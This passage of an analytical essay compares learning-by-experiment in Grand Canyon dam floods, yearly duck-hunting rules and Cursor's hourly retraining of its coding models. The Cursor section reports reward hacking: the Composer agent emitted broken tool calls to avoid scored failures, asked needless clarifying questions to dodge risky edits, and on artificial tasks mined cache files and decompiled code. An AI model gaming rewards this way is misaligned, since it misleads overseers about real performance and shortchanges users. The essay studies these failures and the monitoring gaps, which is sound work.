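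Summer storms in 2021 washed plenty of sand into the river, but officials decided against a controlled flood because Lake Powell was at a record low (Loomis, 2021, *The sand is there, but low water levels halt a controlled flood*). They also decided against one in spring 2025, citing work on the dam and in the river downstream.

Topping and colleagues compared the two periods in five stretches of the river. The table shows the number of years in which the high parts of the sandbars grew.

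| Stretch of river | 2012–2016, out of 5 years | Since 2017, out of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| Upper Marble Canyon | 3 | 2 |
| Lower Marble Canyon | 3 | 1 |
| Eastern Grand Canyon | 2 | 2 |
| East-central Grand Canyon | 3 | 1 |
| West-central Grand Canyon | 4 | 2 |

In total, the bars grew in 15 of 25 cases in the first period and 8 of 40 in the second. The figures are preliminary, and nobody chose the flood years at random, so other changes in the river may explain part of the difference. But results from individual floods also suggest that floods build the bars. Since 2017, about 60% of the monitored bars have grown during floods and only about 10% have shrunk.

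Delaying a flood also wastes sand. As new sand builds up on the riverbed, the bed becomes finer and the river carries more of it away, so managers can't save all the sand from several refused floods for a later one.

Experiments at Glen Canyon, like the cooling trials, are easier to stop than to start. The buildings could go back to a safe controller, but without floods the beaches keep eroding. A rule that makes experiments easy to stop protects a system only if the system's normal operation is harmless.

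### Cold water for the humpback chub

As drought lowers Lake Powell, the dam's turbines draw in warmer water from nearer the surface, and smallmouth bass come through with it. The bass can breed in a warmer river, and they eat the humpback chub, a threatened native fish. The chub has done well lately, partly because it grows faster in warm water. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan* warns that once the bass establish themselves, efforts to control them would be difficult, expensive and probably unsuccessful.

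In 2024 and 2025, managers mixed in cold water from the outlet works to stop smallmouth bass from spawning. The 2024 release cooled the river for about 60 miles. In 2025 they aimed to cool only 30 miles, started later and planned to release less than a quarter as much water through the outlets. Biologists found no young smallmouth bass in either year, and only five bass in more than 20 days of sampling in spring 2026.

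This is encouraging, but there was no similar river without the cold water for comparison. In 2025 managers had also altered a warm side channel where invasive fish gathered, so nobody can separate the two effects for that year. The 2024 result is easier to interpret, but it covers only one year.

By May 2026 the drought was much worse, and Lake Powell was about 24% full. Interior cut the year's releases and brought in water from upstream reservoirs to keep the turbines running. The technical team mostly supported another cold release, and the river was forecast to reach the temperature trigger in the first half of June. In August the Associated Press (2026) reported that Reclamation had refused the release, citing "significant hydropower generation concerns". There was also enough sand for a flood that spring, and the team considered a 12-hour flood on 23 June, but its members were divided.

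Biologists may learn from the refusal, since they can now see what the bass do in a warm year without cold releases. But this is a dangerous way to learn, because if the bass become established, restoring the releases in 2027 may not remove them.

### Learning or delay

Supporters of the programme can point to predictions that failed and plans that changed as a result. The disappointing flood of 1996 led to the sand rule. The April 2023 flood followed low winter releases that had left much of the sand in place. *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River* (Grams, Topping and colleagues, 2025) found that it built sandbars at least as well as the usual autumn floods. In 2024 Interior revised the rule's accounting periods and flood windows. The insect experiment, which held the river steady at weekends so that eggs wouldn't dry out, was meant to increase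 midges. In its first three years caddisflies increased but midges didn't.

Critics can fault the slow pace. Sixteen years passed between the first flood and the standing rule. In September 2017 the work group took on the question of how to plan for the next 20 years, which largely became a project to choose monitoring measures. The group still listed the task as open in August 2026, with a report on the measures in review. Topping and colleagues say the lack of floods since 2017 has hampered learning.

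Both sides are right about different parts of the programme. The scientists have learned a good deal about sand, and many of their findings are reliable enough to act on. Interior has been much less consistent in doing so. Drought explains some of the refusals, and keeping the dam able to generate power is a serious reason to hold back water. But if the programme suspends its experiments whenever conditions are bad, managers will learn mostly about good years, and they now need to know how to run the river in a long drought.

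### What judges required

Many American agencies promise to adapt without saying what would trigger a change. Fischman and Ruhl (2016), in *Judging Adaptive Management Practices of U.S. Agencies*, studied the federal court opinions on adaptive management published up to the start of 2015. They call the weak version of adaptive management "AM-lite". Its plans typically lack clear objectives, monitoring thresholds, or definite actions to take when the data cross one.

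A university summary, *Study cites gap between theory and practice in natural resource management* (2015), describes three of the 53 decisions the study concentrated on. One judge rejected a plan for irrigation in California's Central Valley because it set no threshold of habitat loss that would trigger extra protection for an endangered fish. Another refused to let the government end protection for the grizzly bear, because its plan for a possible loss of the bears' food consisted of vague procedures that might not work. A third criticised promises to take unspecified action at dams on the Columbia River.

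A review by the Environmental Defense Fund (2018), an advocacy group, found that judges tended to uphold plans with specific monitoring, thresholds at which the agency must consider action, and measures to take when a threshold is reached. The court cases don't show how common weak plans are, because people sue over the plans they dislike. Judges also give agencies a lot of discretion, so a plan can survive in court and still be a poor way to learn.

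Glen Canyon's flood rule has nearly everything the judges asked for: a goal, constant monitoring, a numerical threshold and a flood of a definite size. But it doesn't require Interior to release the water. When the sand reaches the threshold, the department has to consider a flood, and the Secretary keeps "sole discretion" over whether to run it. Opponents sued in 2019 to overturn the 2016 plan, and a federal court ruled for the department in *Save the Colorado v. US Department of the Interior* (2024).

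A fully binding trigger could force a flood when the reservoir was dangerously low or workers were repairing the dam. Interior could instead list the acceptable reasons for refusing a flood in advance, each with a number, such as a minimum reservoir level. It could then still refuse a flood in an emergency, but it would have to show that the emergency was on the list.

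## Duck hunting: yearly rules chosen with competing models

When officials refuse a flood at Glen Canyon, the dam keeps operating as before. Duck season in the United States, by contrast, stays closed under a 1918 law until the federal government opens it, so the Fish and Wildlife Service has had to choose a set of hunting rules every year.

In 1995 the Service began using these yearly choices to learn how hunting affects ducks, a method it calls adaptive harvest management. Competing models predicted how many ducks would breed the next spring. After a survey showed how close each prediction came, the Service gave the more accurate models more weight in its next decision. It has since replaced the models, but it still checks predictions against counts every year.

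The models came out of an old argument about whether hunting reduces duck numbers. On one view, hunting deaths are additive, meaning they add to the deaths from hunger, disease and predators. On the other view, they are compensatory, because with fewer ducks competing for food, more of the rest survive the winter. This makes up for the birds shot unless hunting becomes very heavy. If that is right, strict rules limit hunting without leaving more ducks.

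### From the count to the rules

The Service divides the country into four flyways, which follow the birds' main migration routes. In the two middle ones, the Mississippi and Central flyways, the rules depend on the number of mallards breeding in the middle of the continent. Mallards make up a large part of the ducks that hunters take, and biologists have long treated them as a guide to other species. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) sets out the yearly cycle and the decision for the 2025 season:

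1. Count. In spring 2024 survey crews estimated that there were 6.61 million mallards, with a standard error of 0.25 million, and 5.16 million ponds. Ponds matter because mallards raise more young in wet years.
2. Update the models. Analysts compare the count with the previous year's predictions. Until 2022 they then adjusted the weights of four rival models.
3. Look up the rules. A computer program works out in advance which package of rules is best for each combination of mallards and ponds.
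4. Consult and publish. State agencies, a federal committee and the public comment, and the Service sets the limits. Each state then chooses its own season within them.
5. Predict. The models forecast the next count, given the package chosen.

Officials now meet once a year, in autumn, to set rules for the following year. The spring 2024 duck count therefore determined the rules for the season that began in September 2025, and the program has to allow for population changes in between.

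There are only four packages. These are the ones for the Mississippi Flyway:

| Package | Days | Ducks per hunter per day | Expected share of adult male mallards taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Restrictive | 30 | 3, including up to 2 mallards | 5.5% |
| Moderate | 45 | 6, including up to 4 mallards | 9.4% |
| Liberal | 60 | 6, including up to 4 mallards | 11.1% |

The share for a closed season is above zero because hunting would continue in Canada. The moderate and liberal packages also differ in their daily limit on female mallards, which is one under the moderate package and two under the liberal package.

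Here is part of the lookup table for 2025, which assumes that the previous season was liberal:

| Mallards (millions) | 3 million ponds | 4 million ponds | 5 million ponds | 6 million ponds | 7 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive |
| 4.5 | Closed | Restrictive | Restrictive | Restrictive | Liberal |
| 5.0 | Restrictive | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal |
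| 5.5 | Restrictive | Moderate | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |
| 6.0 or more | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal | Liberal |

With 6.61 million mallards, the answer was liberal.

The program needs an objective before it can find the best package. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2021), the objective for the 2022 season was to maximize the number of mallards taken over the long run, but birds taken counted for less if the population was likely to fall below 8.5 million. The 2025 objective dropped this penalty. Maximizing the long-run total still gives some protection, since hunters can't take many ducks from a depleted population. But the penalty had made the rules more cautious, and the 2024 count was well below 8.5 million.

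### Reweighting the models

The original models also covered a disagreement about reproduction. When mallards are plentiful, they compete with each other and each female raises fewer young. Ecologists disagreed about whether this effect, called density dependence, was strong or weak in mallards. Combining the two views of hunting deaths with the two views of reproduction gave four models. Hunting does the most lasting damage if deaths are additive and density dependence is weak, because the population then recovers slowly.

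In the Ducks Unlimited Podcast's *RELOADED EP223*, Jim Nichols, one of the method's designers, compares managing without a model to letting a monkey choose the action by flipping a coin.

After each count, a model's new weight is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to what the survey found. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1:

new weight = (old weight × probability) / (sum of the same product over all models)

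Suppose there are just two models, with equal weights. The first predicts 8.0 million mallards and the second predicts 9.0 million, and both allow for chance errors with a standard deviation σ of 0.7 million. The survey then finds 8.4 million. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability is proportional to exp(−(count − prediction)²/2σ²):

- First model: exp(−0.4²/0.98) = 0.849
- Second model: exp(−0.6²/0.98) = 0.693

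The first model's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.849/(0.5 × 0.849 + 0.5 × 0.693) = 0.55, and the second's falls to 0.45.

The weights barely change because misses of 0.4 and 0.6 million are both ordinary when chance errors are this large. Even if the first model were exactly right, the count would land closer to the second model's prediction about one year in four. A chance error of 0.7 million is realistic, since the Service's current model leaves year-to-year variation of about 9% unexplained, or roughly 0.75 million birds in a population of 8 million.

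Several years of data can provide much more evidence about which model is right, but only if the models' predictions keep differing. When the predictions differ by d, the odds on the right model multiply by exp(d²/2σ²) in a typical year. If d is 1 million, the factor is 2.8, and even odds rise past 19 to 1 in three years. If d is 0.2 million, the factor is 1.04, and reaching the same odds takes about 72 years.

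The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *AHM Report 2005* (2005) and the reports from other years show how the real weights moved:

| Year | Weight on additive deaths | Weight on weak density dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 50% | 50% |
| 2005 | 58% | 91% |
| 2007 | 60% | 90% |
| 2019 | 72% | over 99% |

In 2007 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service still called the evidence for additive deaths equivocal, and odds of 72 to 28 after 24 years are a weak answer to the question hunters cared about most. The models of reproduction were probably easier to tell apart because the number of mallards varied widely on its own, from 6.3 to 11.9 million between 1992 and 2019, while the hunting rules hardly changed.

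### Why the programme lasted

Most of the adaptive-management projects that Walters counted never got as far as an experiment. Duck managers had several advantages, including existing long-running surveys, so the programme didn't depend on an agency finding money for new ones. The current mallard model uses counts going back to 1974.

The people who would have to live with the results helped design the method. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest management working group meeting report* (2023) dates the working group to 1992, three years before the first decision. Its members came from the Service, the US Geological Survey, the Canadian Wildlife Service and the four flyway councils, which represent state wildlife agencies. Because they agreed on an objective, they could treat disagreements about biology as competing models, and the next count might help to decide between them. There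 were only a few packages of rules to choose from, so nobody had to negotiate the exact season length or bag limit.

The yearly deadline mattered as much, because nobody could hunt if the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service put off its decision, whereas an official who put off a fishery experiment could go on managing the fishery as before. The Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026) reports that the final rules for the 2018 to 2025 seasons came out an average of seven days before hunting began.

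The parties did renegotiate some of the rules. In 2003 the flyway councils asked the Service not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later the Service stopped counting Alaskan birds in this population, so it had to lower the threshold. Subtracting the number of Alaskan birds in 1985 gave 5.25 million, but in simulations this made closed seasons 70% more frequent. The Service settled on 4.75 million, which kept the strategy's expected results about the same. The correction was reasonable, but it shows that a technical adjustment few hunters would notice can greatly change how often seasons close.

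The pandemic then stopped most of the surveys in 2020 and 2021. The Service kept the weights unchanged and used predictions in place of counts. It predicted 8.62 million mallards for 2021. Survey crews found 7.38 million in 2022, down from 9.73 million in 2019. Under the 2025 table, all three figures lead to the liberal package, so the missing counts may not have changed the rules.

### Thirty years of liberal rules

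The programme may also have lasted because it has never required mallard hunters to give anything up. Brett Leach of the Arkansas Game and Fish Commission says the liberal framework of 60-day seasons has been in place since 1995, whether counts were high or low. The Service wrote in 2024 that it had no experience with the restrictive or moderate packages. Every count since 1992 has been above 6 million, so the 2025 table would have prescribed the liberal package every year.

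This makes it hard to learn what hunting does. Suppose that in a liberal season hunters kill 14% of mallards, including birds they wound and lose, and 60% of all mallards survive the year. Both views of hunting deaths can fit those figures, and they differ only in what would happen if hunters killed fewer. A restrictive season would roughly halve the kill to 7%. Survival would then rise to 0.60 × 0.93/0.86 = 65% if deaths are additive, but stay at 60% if they are fully compensatory. With 8 million mallards, the two predictions differ by about 0.4 million birds.

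With chance errors of 0.7 million, reaching odds of 19 to 1 would take nearly 20 years of restrictive seasons. Closing the season would cut the kill to about 1% and separate the models faster, but would still take five or six years without duck hunting.

These figures are the best defence of the Service's approach, which it calls passive learning. A deliberate experiment would impose large losses on hunters and might still take decades. The uncertainty may also have done little harm so far, because it matters only when the rival models lead to different packages, and with this many mallards they may have led to the same one.

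Older records also provide some contrast. The Service based the liberal package on the rules of 1979–1984, the moderate one on those of 1985–1987 and the restrictive one on those of 1988–1993. Its current model uses data from all three periods. But if managers tightened the rules because ducks were scarce, it is hard to separate the effect of the rules from the effect of whatever made the ducks scarce.

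HuntingLife reports a spring 2026 count of 5.9 million mallards, 11% fewer than in 2025 and 26% below the long-term average. That count covers a slightly different area from the 2025 lookup table, but it is close to the level at which the table starts to prescribe tighter rules in dry years. If the count keeps falling, managers will have to decide whether to shorten the season, with little recent evidence on whether shorter seasons help.

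Ducks Unlimited, a conservation group with close ties to hunters, quotes scientists in its *Waterfowl Season Outlook* who reject the idea that hunting explains the decline. They argue that water on the prairies affects yearly changes in duck numbers far more than hunting does. The Service also estimates that an extra million ponds raises reproduction enough to offset the crowding from about 2.5 million extra mallards. The scientists' argument is good evidence that drought matters, but it is weak evidence against an effect of hunting. When the rules stay the same every year, hunting could keep the population lower without explaining much of the change from one year to the next.

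### When every model is wrong

Reweighting only compares the models with each other. If the survey in the earlier example had found 11.0 million mallards instead of 8.4 million, the count would have been nearly three standard deviations above the second model's prediction and more than four above the first's. Both models would probably be wrong, but the formula would still give the second a weight of over 99%.

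In 1999, the count rose from 9.9 to 11.1 million, and all four models underestimated the increase. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service suggested that they might all be missing an important influence on the population. In a 2002 revision, described in *Adaptive Harvest Management 2002 Duck Hunting Season*, the Service corrected an 11% upward bias in the models' growth rates and changed the reweighting to account for all sources of prediction error.

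A high weight doesn't prove that the biology behind a model is right either. The Service warns that a model can predict the count well for reasons that have little to do with its hypothesis. Managers can reduce this risk by doing two things the formula can't: checking each prediction against the count itself as well as against the other models, and adding a new model when all of them keep missing in the same direction.

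### What hunters do with the rules

The Service can allow 60 days and six ducks, but the number of birds shot also depends on the weather, the timing of the migration and how often people hunt.

To measure the result, biologists put numbered bands on ducks' legs before the season, and hunters report the bands they find. If hunters report 80 of 1,000 banded mallards, and studies with reward bands show that they report 80% of the banded birds they take, they took about 100, or 10% of those banded.

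The packages differ less than their names suggest. The Service expects hunters to take 9.4% of adult male mallards in a moderate season and 11.1% in a liberal one, with standard deviations of 2.1 and 1.6 percentage points, so hunters could easily shoot as many birds in a moderate season as in a liberal one. In the Pacific Flyway, analysts compared mallards banded in 1990–1995 with those banded in 2002–2007 and found no apparent link between the rules and the share taken, although the measurement methods had also changed.

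In 2002, the Service let seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later. Analysts expected the share of mallards taken to rise by about 15%. By 2024, they estimated the increase at about 4%, with enough uncertainty that the true effect could be zero. The Service cautions that a reliable answer would need control areas and randomly assigned rules, which it has never had.

The program accounts for partial control by treating each package as a range of possible harvests. Analysts update the range for the liberal package as band reports come in, but the ranges for the other two still rest largely on assumptions about how they compare with the liberal one.

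### Revisions since 2022

In 2022 the Service replaced the four mallard models with a single integrated population model, which combines the counts, the band reports and the ratio of young to adult birds that hunters shoot. The old models treated hunting deaths as either additive or compensatory, while the new one estimates how additive they are and revises the estimate every year.

By the 2024 estimates, about 76% of adult male mallards would survive a year without hunting, and about 69% survive when hunters take the share expected in a liberal season. If hunting deaths were fully additive, the second figure would be about 66%. For adult males, the effect of hunting therefore seems to lie between the two old views, about two-thirds of the way towards additive. That is more useful to know than a 72% weight on one extreme. But with a single model, analysts have no competing predictions to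 compare each year, so they have to find its structural errors some other way.

A new model changed the hunting rules for another duck, the northern pintail. For the 2022 season, with a predicted 2.5 million pintails, the old strategy allowed each hunter one a day. For 2025, the new strategy allowed three, even though the count was lower, at 1.97 million. If hunters do take many more pintails, later counts will test the new model. The mallard models never had such a test because the mallard rules stayed the same for 30 years.

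Mallard hunters have seen no such change. Outdoor News reported that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's analysis for the 2026 season pointed to liberal rules in all four flyways. The Service will use the counts in its *Waterfowl Population Status Report 2026* (2026) to help set the rules for 2027–28, which Ducks Unlimited expects to be liberal too.

Under a rule published on 31 August 2026, however, the Service will authorise hunting through a memorandum every three years instead of new regulations every year. It will still review the counts and decide on harvest levels annually, and it promises to update the memorandum early if its decision frameworks indicate that a change is needed. This should save a lot of paperwork, but it also means that existing limits can stay in force when a decision is late, whereas previously the season would have stayed closed.

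The pandemic and budget problems showed how much the method depends on surveys, and the working group is also studying what would happen if surveys became less frequent. The mallard population fell by about a quarter between the 2019 and 2022 counts.

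## Cursor: coding models retrained within hours on users' responses

Duck managers get one count a year, whereas in 2025 the software company Cursor was retraining one of its coding models on users' responses about every two hours. That model was handling over 400 million requests a day. In March 2026 Cursor described retraining a more powerful model, which carries out whole programming tasks, in much the same way.

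Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor now belongs to SpaceX and is called Grok Build. Cursor published its two posts on live training before the sale.

### When to suggest nothing

The first model, Tab, autocompletes code. Each time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Tab predicts the next edit, which the editor may show as a suggestion. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or ignores it and keeps typing.

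A good autocomplete should sometimes suggest nothing, because wrong suggestions are distracting and the code so far doesn't always reveal what the programmer wants next. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how GitHub Copilot, a rival product, filtered its suggestions in 2022. A small statistical model scored each suggestion using 11 facts, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to stop producing bad suggestions, so it changed the reward used to train Tab.

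Jackson and his co-authors illustrate the reward with three numbers. The model gets 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is above zero only when p is more than 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Showing nothing earns 0, so the model gets the highest reward by showing the first suggestion and holding back the second. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would lower the threshold to 10%. Cursor's real reward also took account of a suggestion's size and of further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

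### Learning from random variation

Cursor used a policy gradient to turn these rewards into changes in the model's weights. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and here the policy is the Tab model. The model gives each possible output a probability and picks one partly at random. Training then makes that output slightly more likely in similar situations if it earned a positive reward, and less likely if the reward was negative.

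The standard formula is

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)].

Here J is the average reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. E means an average over everything the model does in use, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that increases a quantity fastest. Each response therefore changes the weights in proportion to the reward, making the same action more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

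Suppose that in one situation the model shows a certain suggestion with probability q and otherwise shows nothing. If training adjusts the log-odds of q, the formula gives an average push of

q(1 − q)(p − 0.25).

With p at 40% and q at 50%, the push is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.0375, so the suggestion becomes more common. If q is only 1%, the push is about 25 times weaker. If q is zero, there is no push, because a model that never shows the suggestion produces no evidence that people would accept it. The old records used in the cooling plant research had the same problem.

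The randomness in the model's output serves the same purpose as the planned perturbations in a chemical plant, except that its size isn't fixed in advance by an engineer. Tab's users are protected because they see each suggestion before it changes anything.

Each response is also a very noisy measurement. If users accept 30% of some kind of suggestion, the average reward is 0.05, but individual rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.46. The average will be two standard errors above zero only after (2 × 0.46/0.05)², or about 340, responses. A plant with one reading a day would need most of a year to collect that many. Tab was receiving more than 4,600 requests a second, although not every request led to a suggestion.

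### Why Cursor releases new versions so often

The formula averages over what the current model does, but after an update the existing records come from the previous model. If the update makes Tab offer long suggestions more freely, the old records contain few responses to the long suggestions it now makes. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy, and the only way to get more of it is to release the new version and see how people respond.

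When Jackson and colleagues wrote about Tab, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. They thought the process could become much faster. Quick release is part of the learning method, so there is little time to check each version. A safety test that took a full day before each release would reduce the pace to less than one round a day.

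The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and users would accept about 303. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 700 to 487. Nearly all the gain therefore came from interrupting people less, which is a real benefit. However, the post doesn't explain how Cursor compared the two models, so a difference in users or projects could account for some of the improvement.

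### A new Composer every five hours

Composer, the second model, is an agent. A programmer describes a task, and Composer reads files, edits them and runs commands. Its mistakes can do more damage than a bad autocomplete suggestion, since some of its actions take effect before anyone has checked the result.

Companies mostly train such agents in simulated coding environments. A simulated computer can be very close to a real one, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate. Training on live sessions avoids the problem, because the users are real. Each cycle has five steps:

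1. Collect responses. Users work with the current checkpoint, and software gathers billions of tokens (fragments of text) from their sessions.
2. Compute rewards. The software converts what users did into reward signals.
3. Update the weights. Training adjusts all of them in the direction that the rewards favour.
4. Test the new version. Cursor runs it through sets of programming tasks, including its own CursorBench, and looks for any significant decline.
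5. Deploy it. If the test results are good, the new version goes to users and the next cycle can begin.

The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The fourth step is an important safeguard with no equivalent in the earlier post on Tab.

Cursor measured the effect of this training on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

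| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

Testing both versions at once is a good method, because a busy week or a change in the program affects both groups. But Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error or starting values. If the changes are relative and, for example, 80 of every 100 edits used to stay in the code, about 82 stay there now. The improvement is small, and the largest of the three changes is in speed.

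The first figure has another weakness. Part of Composer's reward came from its edits, so training may have targeted something very close to what the test measured. If so, the result is good evidence that the training worked as designed, but weaker evidence that the code got better.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. For example, a model might split its code into needlessly small functions because the scoring software penalises complicated ones. Live training offers more opportunities for this than simulation does, because the model can gain as much reward from a mistake in how the company collects its data as from a mistake in the reward itself.

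Composer's first hack exploited the way Cursor collected data. To read a file or run a command, the model writes a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally threw the example away if the format was invalid. Composer then began to produce broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, a proper attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. A broken call scores nothing because the example never reaches the training software. Training on each failure makes a proper attempt less likely, and since the probabilities of all outputs must add up to 1, the alternatives, including broken calls, become more likely.

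The post describes the model as doing this deliberately, but the behavior can be explained without intention. Doing nothing scored better than probably failing, which is also why Tab stopped showing poor suggestions. Cursor had intentionally set a score of zero for doing nothing in Tab, but had created one by accident in Composer, much as a chemist would by leaving abandoned batches out of the average yield.

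Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken tool calls as failures. Jackson and his co-authors don't explain how anyone discovered it.

The second hack was harder to recognise. Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask a question when a request is ambiguous, so no single question would have looked like cheating.

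Cursor's aggregate monitoring data showed that Composer was making edits less often. Because of a quirk in the reward, asking questions remained the better choice, and without a correction the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. The rate stabilised after Cursor changed the reward function, but the company has published neither the old formula nor the new one.

### Do real users make cheating harder?

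Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, but argue that a model is less likely to get away with it. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and will object when it cheats, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

Cursor's later post *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives this some support. It describes cheating on artificial tasks, including some in which Cursor had removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it. Once, the model found a leftover cache file and extracted the description of a deleted function from it. Another time, it decompiled Java code to work out how an outside library behaved. These tricks help when someone has hidden the answer. A programmer who asks for a new feature hasn't hidden a copy of it, and would probably welcome one if the model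 found it.

But real users didn't stop either of Composer's own hacks. People who received a broken tool call were presumably annoyed, but the filter discarded the whole example, including their reactions. People who received an unnecessary question may not have realised that the model could have made the edit. Employees noticed that second hack by watching the overall figures. Cursor also caught the cheating on artificial tasks by monitoring, with AI agents helping to search for it, so a company can find reward hacks without experimenting on its customers.

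The argument also depends on the reward truly capturing what users want, a condition the Composer post states openly. If it does, raising the reward makes the model better by definition, but there is also nothing to hack. In practice, it matters how far the reward can depart from what users want before anyone finds out.

GitHub's experience suggests that a measure based on real users' choices can differ considerably from what those users need. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally trained Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. The acceptance rate had looked fine, and GitHub credits feedback from developers, who said it didn't reflect what they needed. GitHub then added other measures, including how many characters users accepted and kept.

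Whether users keep code is a better measure than whether they accept it, but it misses harm that appears later. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A security flaw might go unnoticed for a year, during which the edit would count as a success. Users may also approve of an answer because it is agreeable. The people whose personal data the finished program handles never give the model any feedback.

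Cursor expects feedback to arrive more slowly as agents take on longer tasks and return to the user only every few hours. Jackson and his co-authors think it will also be clearer, because users will be judging finished work. That seems right, but slower feedback conflicts with the need for fresh data. If a task takes six hours and a new version comes out every five, all the feedback concerns a version that Cursor has already replaced. The company would have to release new versions less often or train on older data, which by its own account makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

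### What Cursor has not published

The only publicly known safeguards for Composer are tests before each release and some monitoring afterwards. Google listed eight safeguards for its cooling software, even though the worst likely outcome there was an overheated building. Cursor's two posts are short accounts for programmers, and the company may well have safeguards that it didn't describe.

Cursor tests each version to make sure it is not significantly worse than the one before, but neither post gives a limit on how far the model may drift over many updates. Suppose each update makes Composer 0.5% less likely to edit when it should, and the tests can't detect a decline smaller than 2%. Every version would pass, but at four updates a day, that likelihood would fall by about a quarter in two weeks (0.995^56 ≈ 0.76). Also comparing each new version with a fixed older one would catch the decline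 and take little extra effort.

Cursor also hasn't published a rule for rollback. It saves checkpoints, so it can presumably return to an earlier one quickly, but it hasn't disclosed which measurement would trigger a return or who would decide. Going back would not repair the code that a faulty version had already written. In this respect, though, programmers are better off than fishery managers, because most programmers keep earlier versions of their files and can undo a bad edit once they know about it.

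The posts also report no outside review and no measure of slow harms, such as bugs or security flaws that surface weeks after an edit. At Glen Canyon a separate scientific centre does the measuring, but Cursor itself designs the reward, runs the tests, watches the results and earns money from the product. Neither post mentions a way for users to stay on an older version.

### Later models and other companies

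It is unclear whether Cursor still runs the five-hour cycle. Composer 2.5 was in service in November 2026, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault in it. In its account of how it made the model, Cursor describes using 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2 and a new way to correct specific mistakes, but doesn't mention live training.

That method addresses a weakness of policy gradients. A long session may include hundreds of tool calls, and a single score for the whole session has little effect on any one bad call. Cursor therefore goes back to the point of the mistake and inserts a hint, such as a list of the tools that actually exist. The hint leads the model to give better options a higher probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, at that point only. This correction is more targeted than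 a reward, and people can read the hint to see which behaviour it was meant to change, but they still have to test for side effects.

Cursor has also used its records for slower training. Cursor says it trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, on data that included trillions of tokens of real interactions between developers and agents. A model trained in one long run can pick up the same bad habits from users' behaviour, but its makers can test it before release.

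GitHub also retrains its models, but much less often than Cursor. *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions* describes how GitHub used reinforcement learning and several major updates to improve Copilot's predictions of a programmer's next edit. Those updates came as separate releases, months into the product's life.

Anyone with enough users can now copy the faster method. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* explains how to build a version of Tab's training loop with open-source software. The software records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. If someone spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion and then accepts it, the model is therefore trained as if they had rejected it. Because of this small technical choice, the model may learn to avoid long suggestions, which take longer to read, even when people find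 them useful.

### Whose work trains the models

Users can stop Cursor from training on their data by turning on a setting called Privacy Mode. When it is off, the company may use their code, prompts and editor actions to train its models, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

Privacy Mode's default setting depends on the kind of account. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes Cursor's security page as saying that the mode is on by default for team members. Individuals choose when they create an account, and Martisiute (2026), in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide*, describes accidentally allowing training. Defra, a British government department, tells staff in its guidance, *Cursor*, not to use the standard mode for government work because it collects too much data.

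These defaults probably affect what the models learn. If most teams keep Privacy Mode on, the responses used for training come mainly from individuals, whose projects and habits may differ from those of a large company. The updated model could then get better for hobbyists but worse for a bank, and the decline wouldn't show up in the data because none of it came from the bank's programmers.

Agreeing to share data is also different from agreeing to take part in an experiment. The policy covers what Cursor may do with a user's records, but it doesn't mention that the model they are using may be a few hours old or that they may be in an A/B test. Privacy Mode keeps a user's work out of the training data, but nothing in the policy or the two posts suggests that it keeps them on a stable version.

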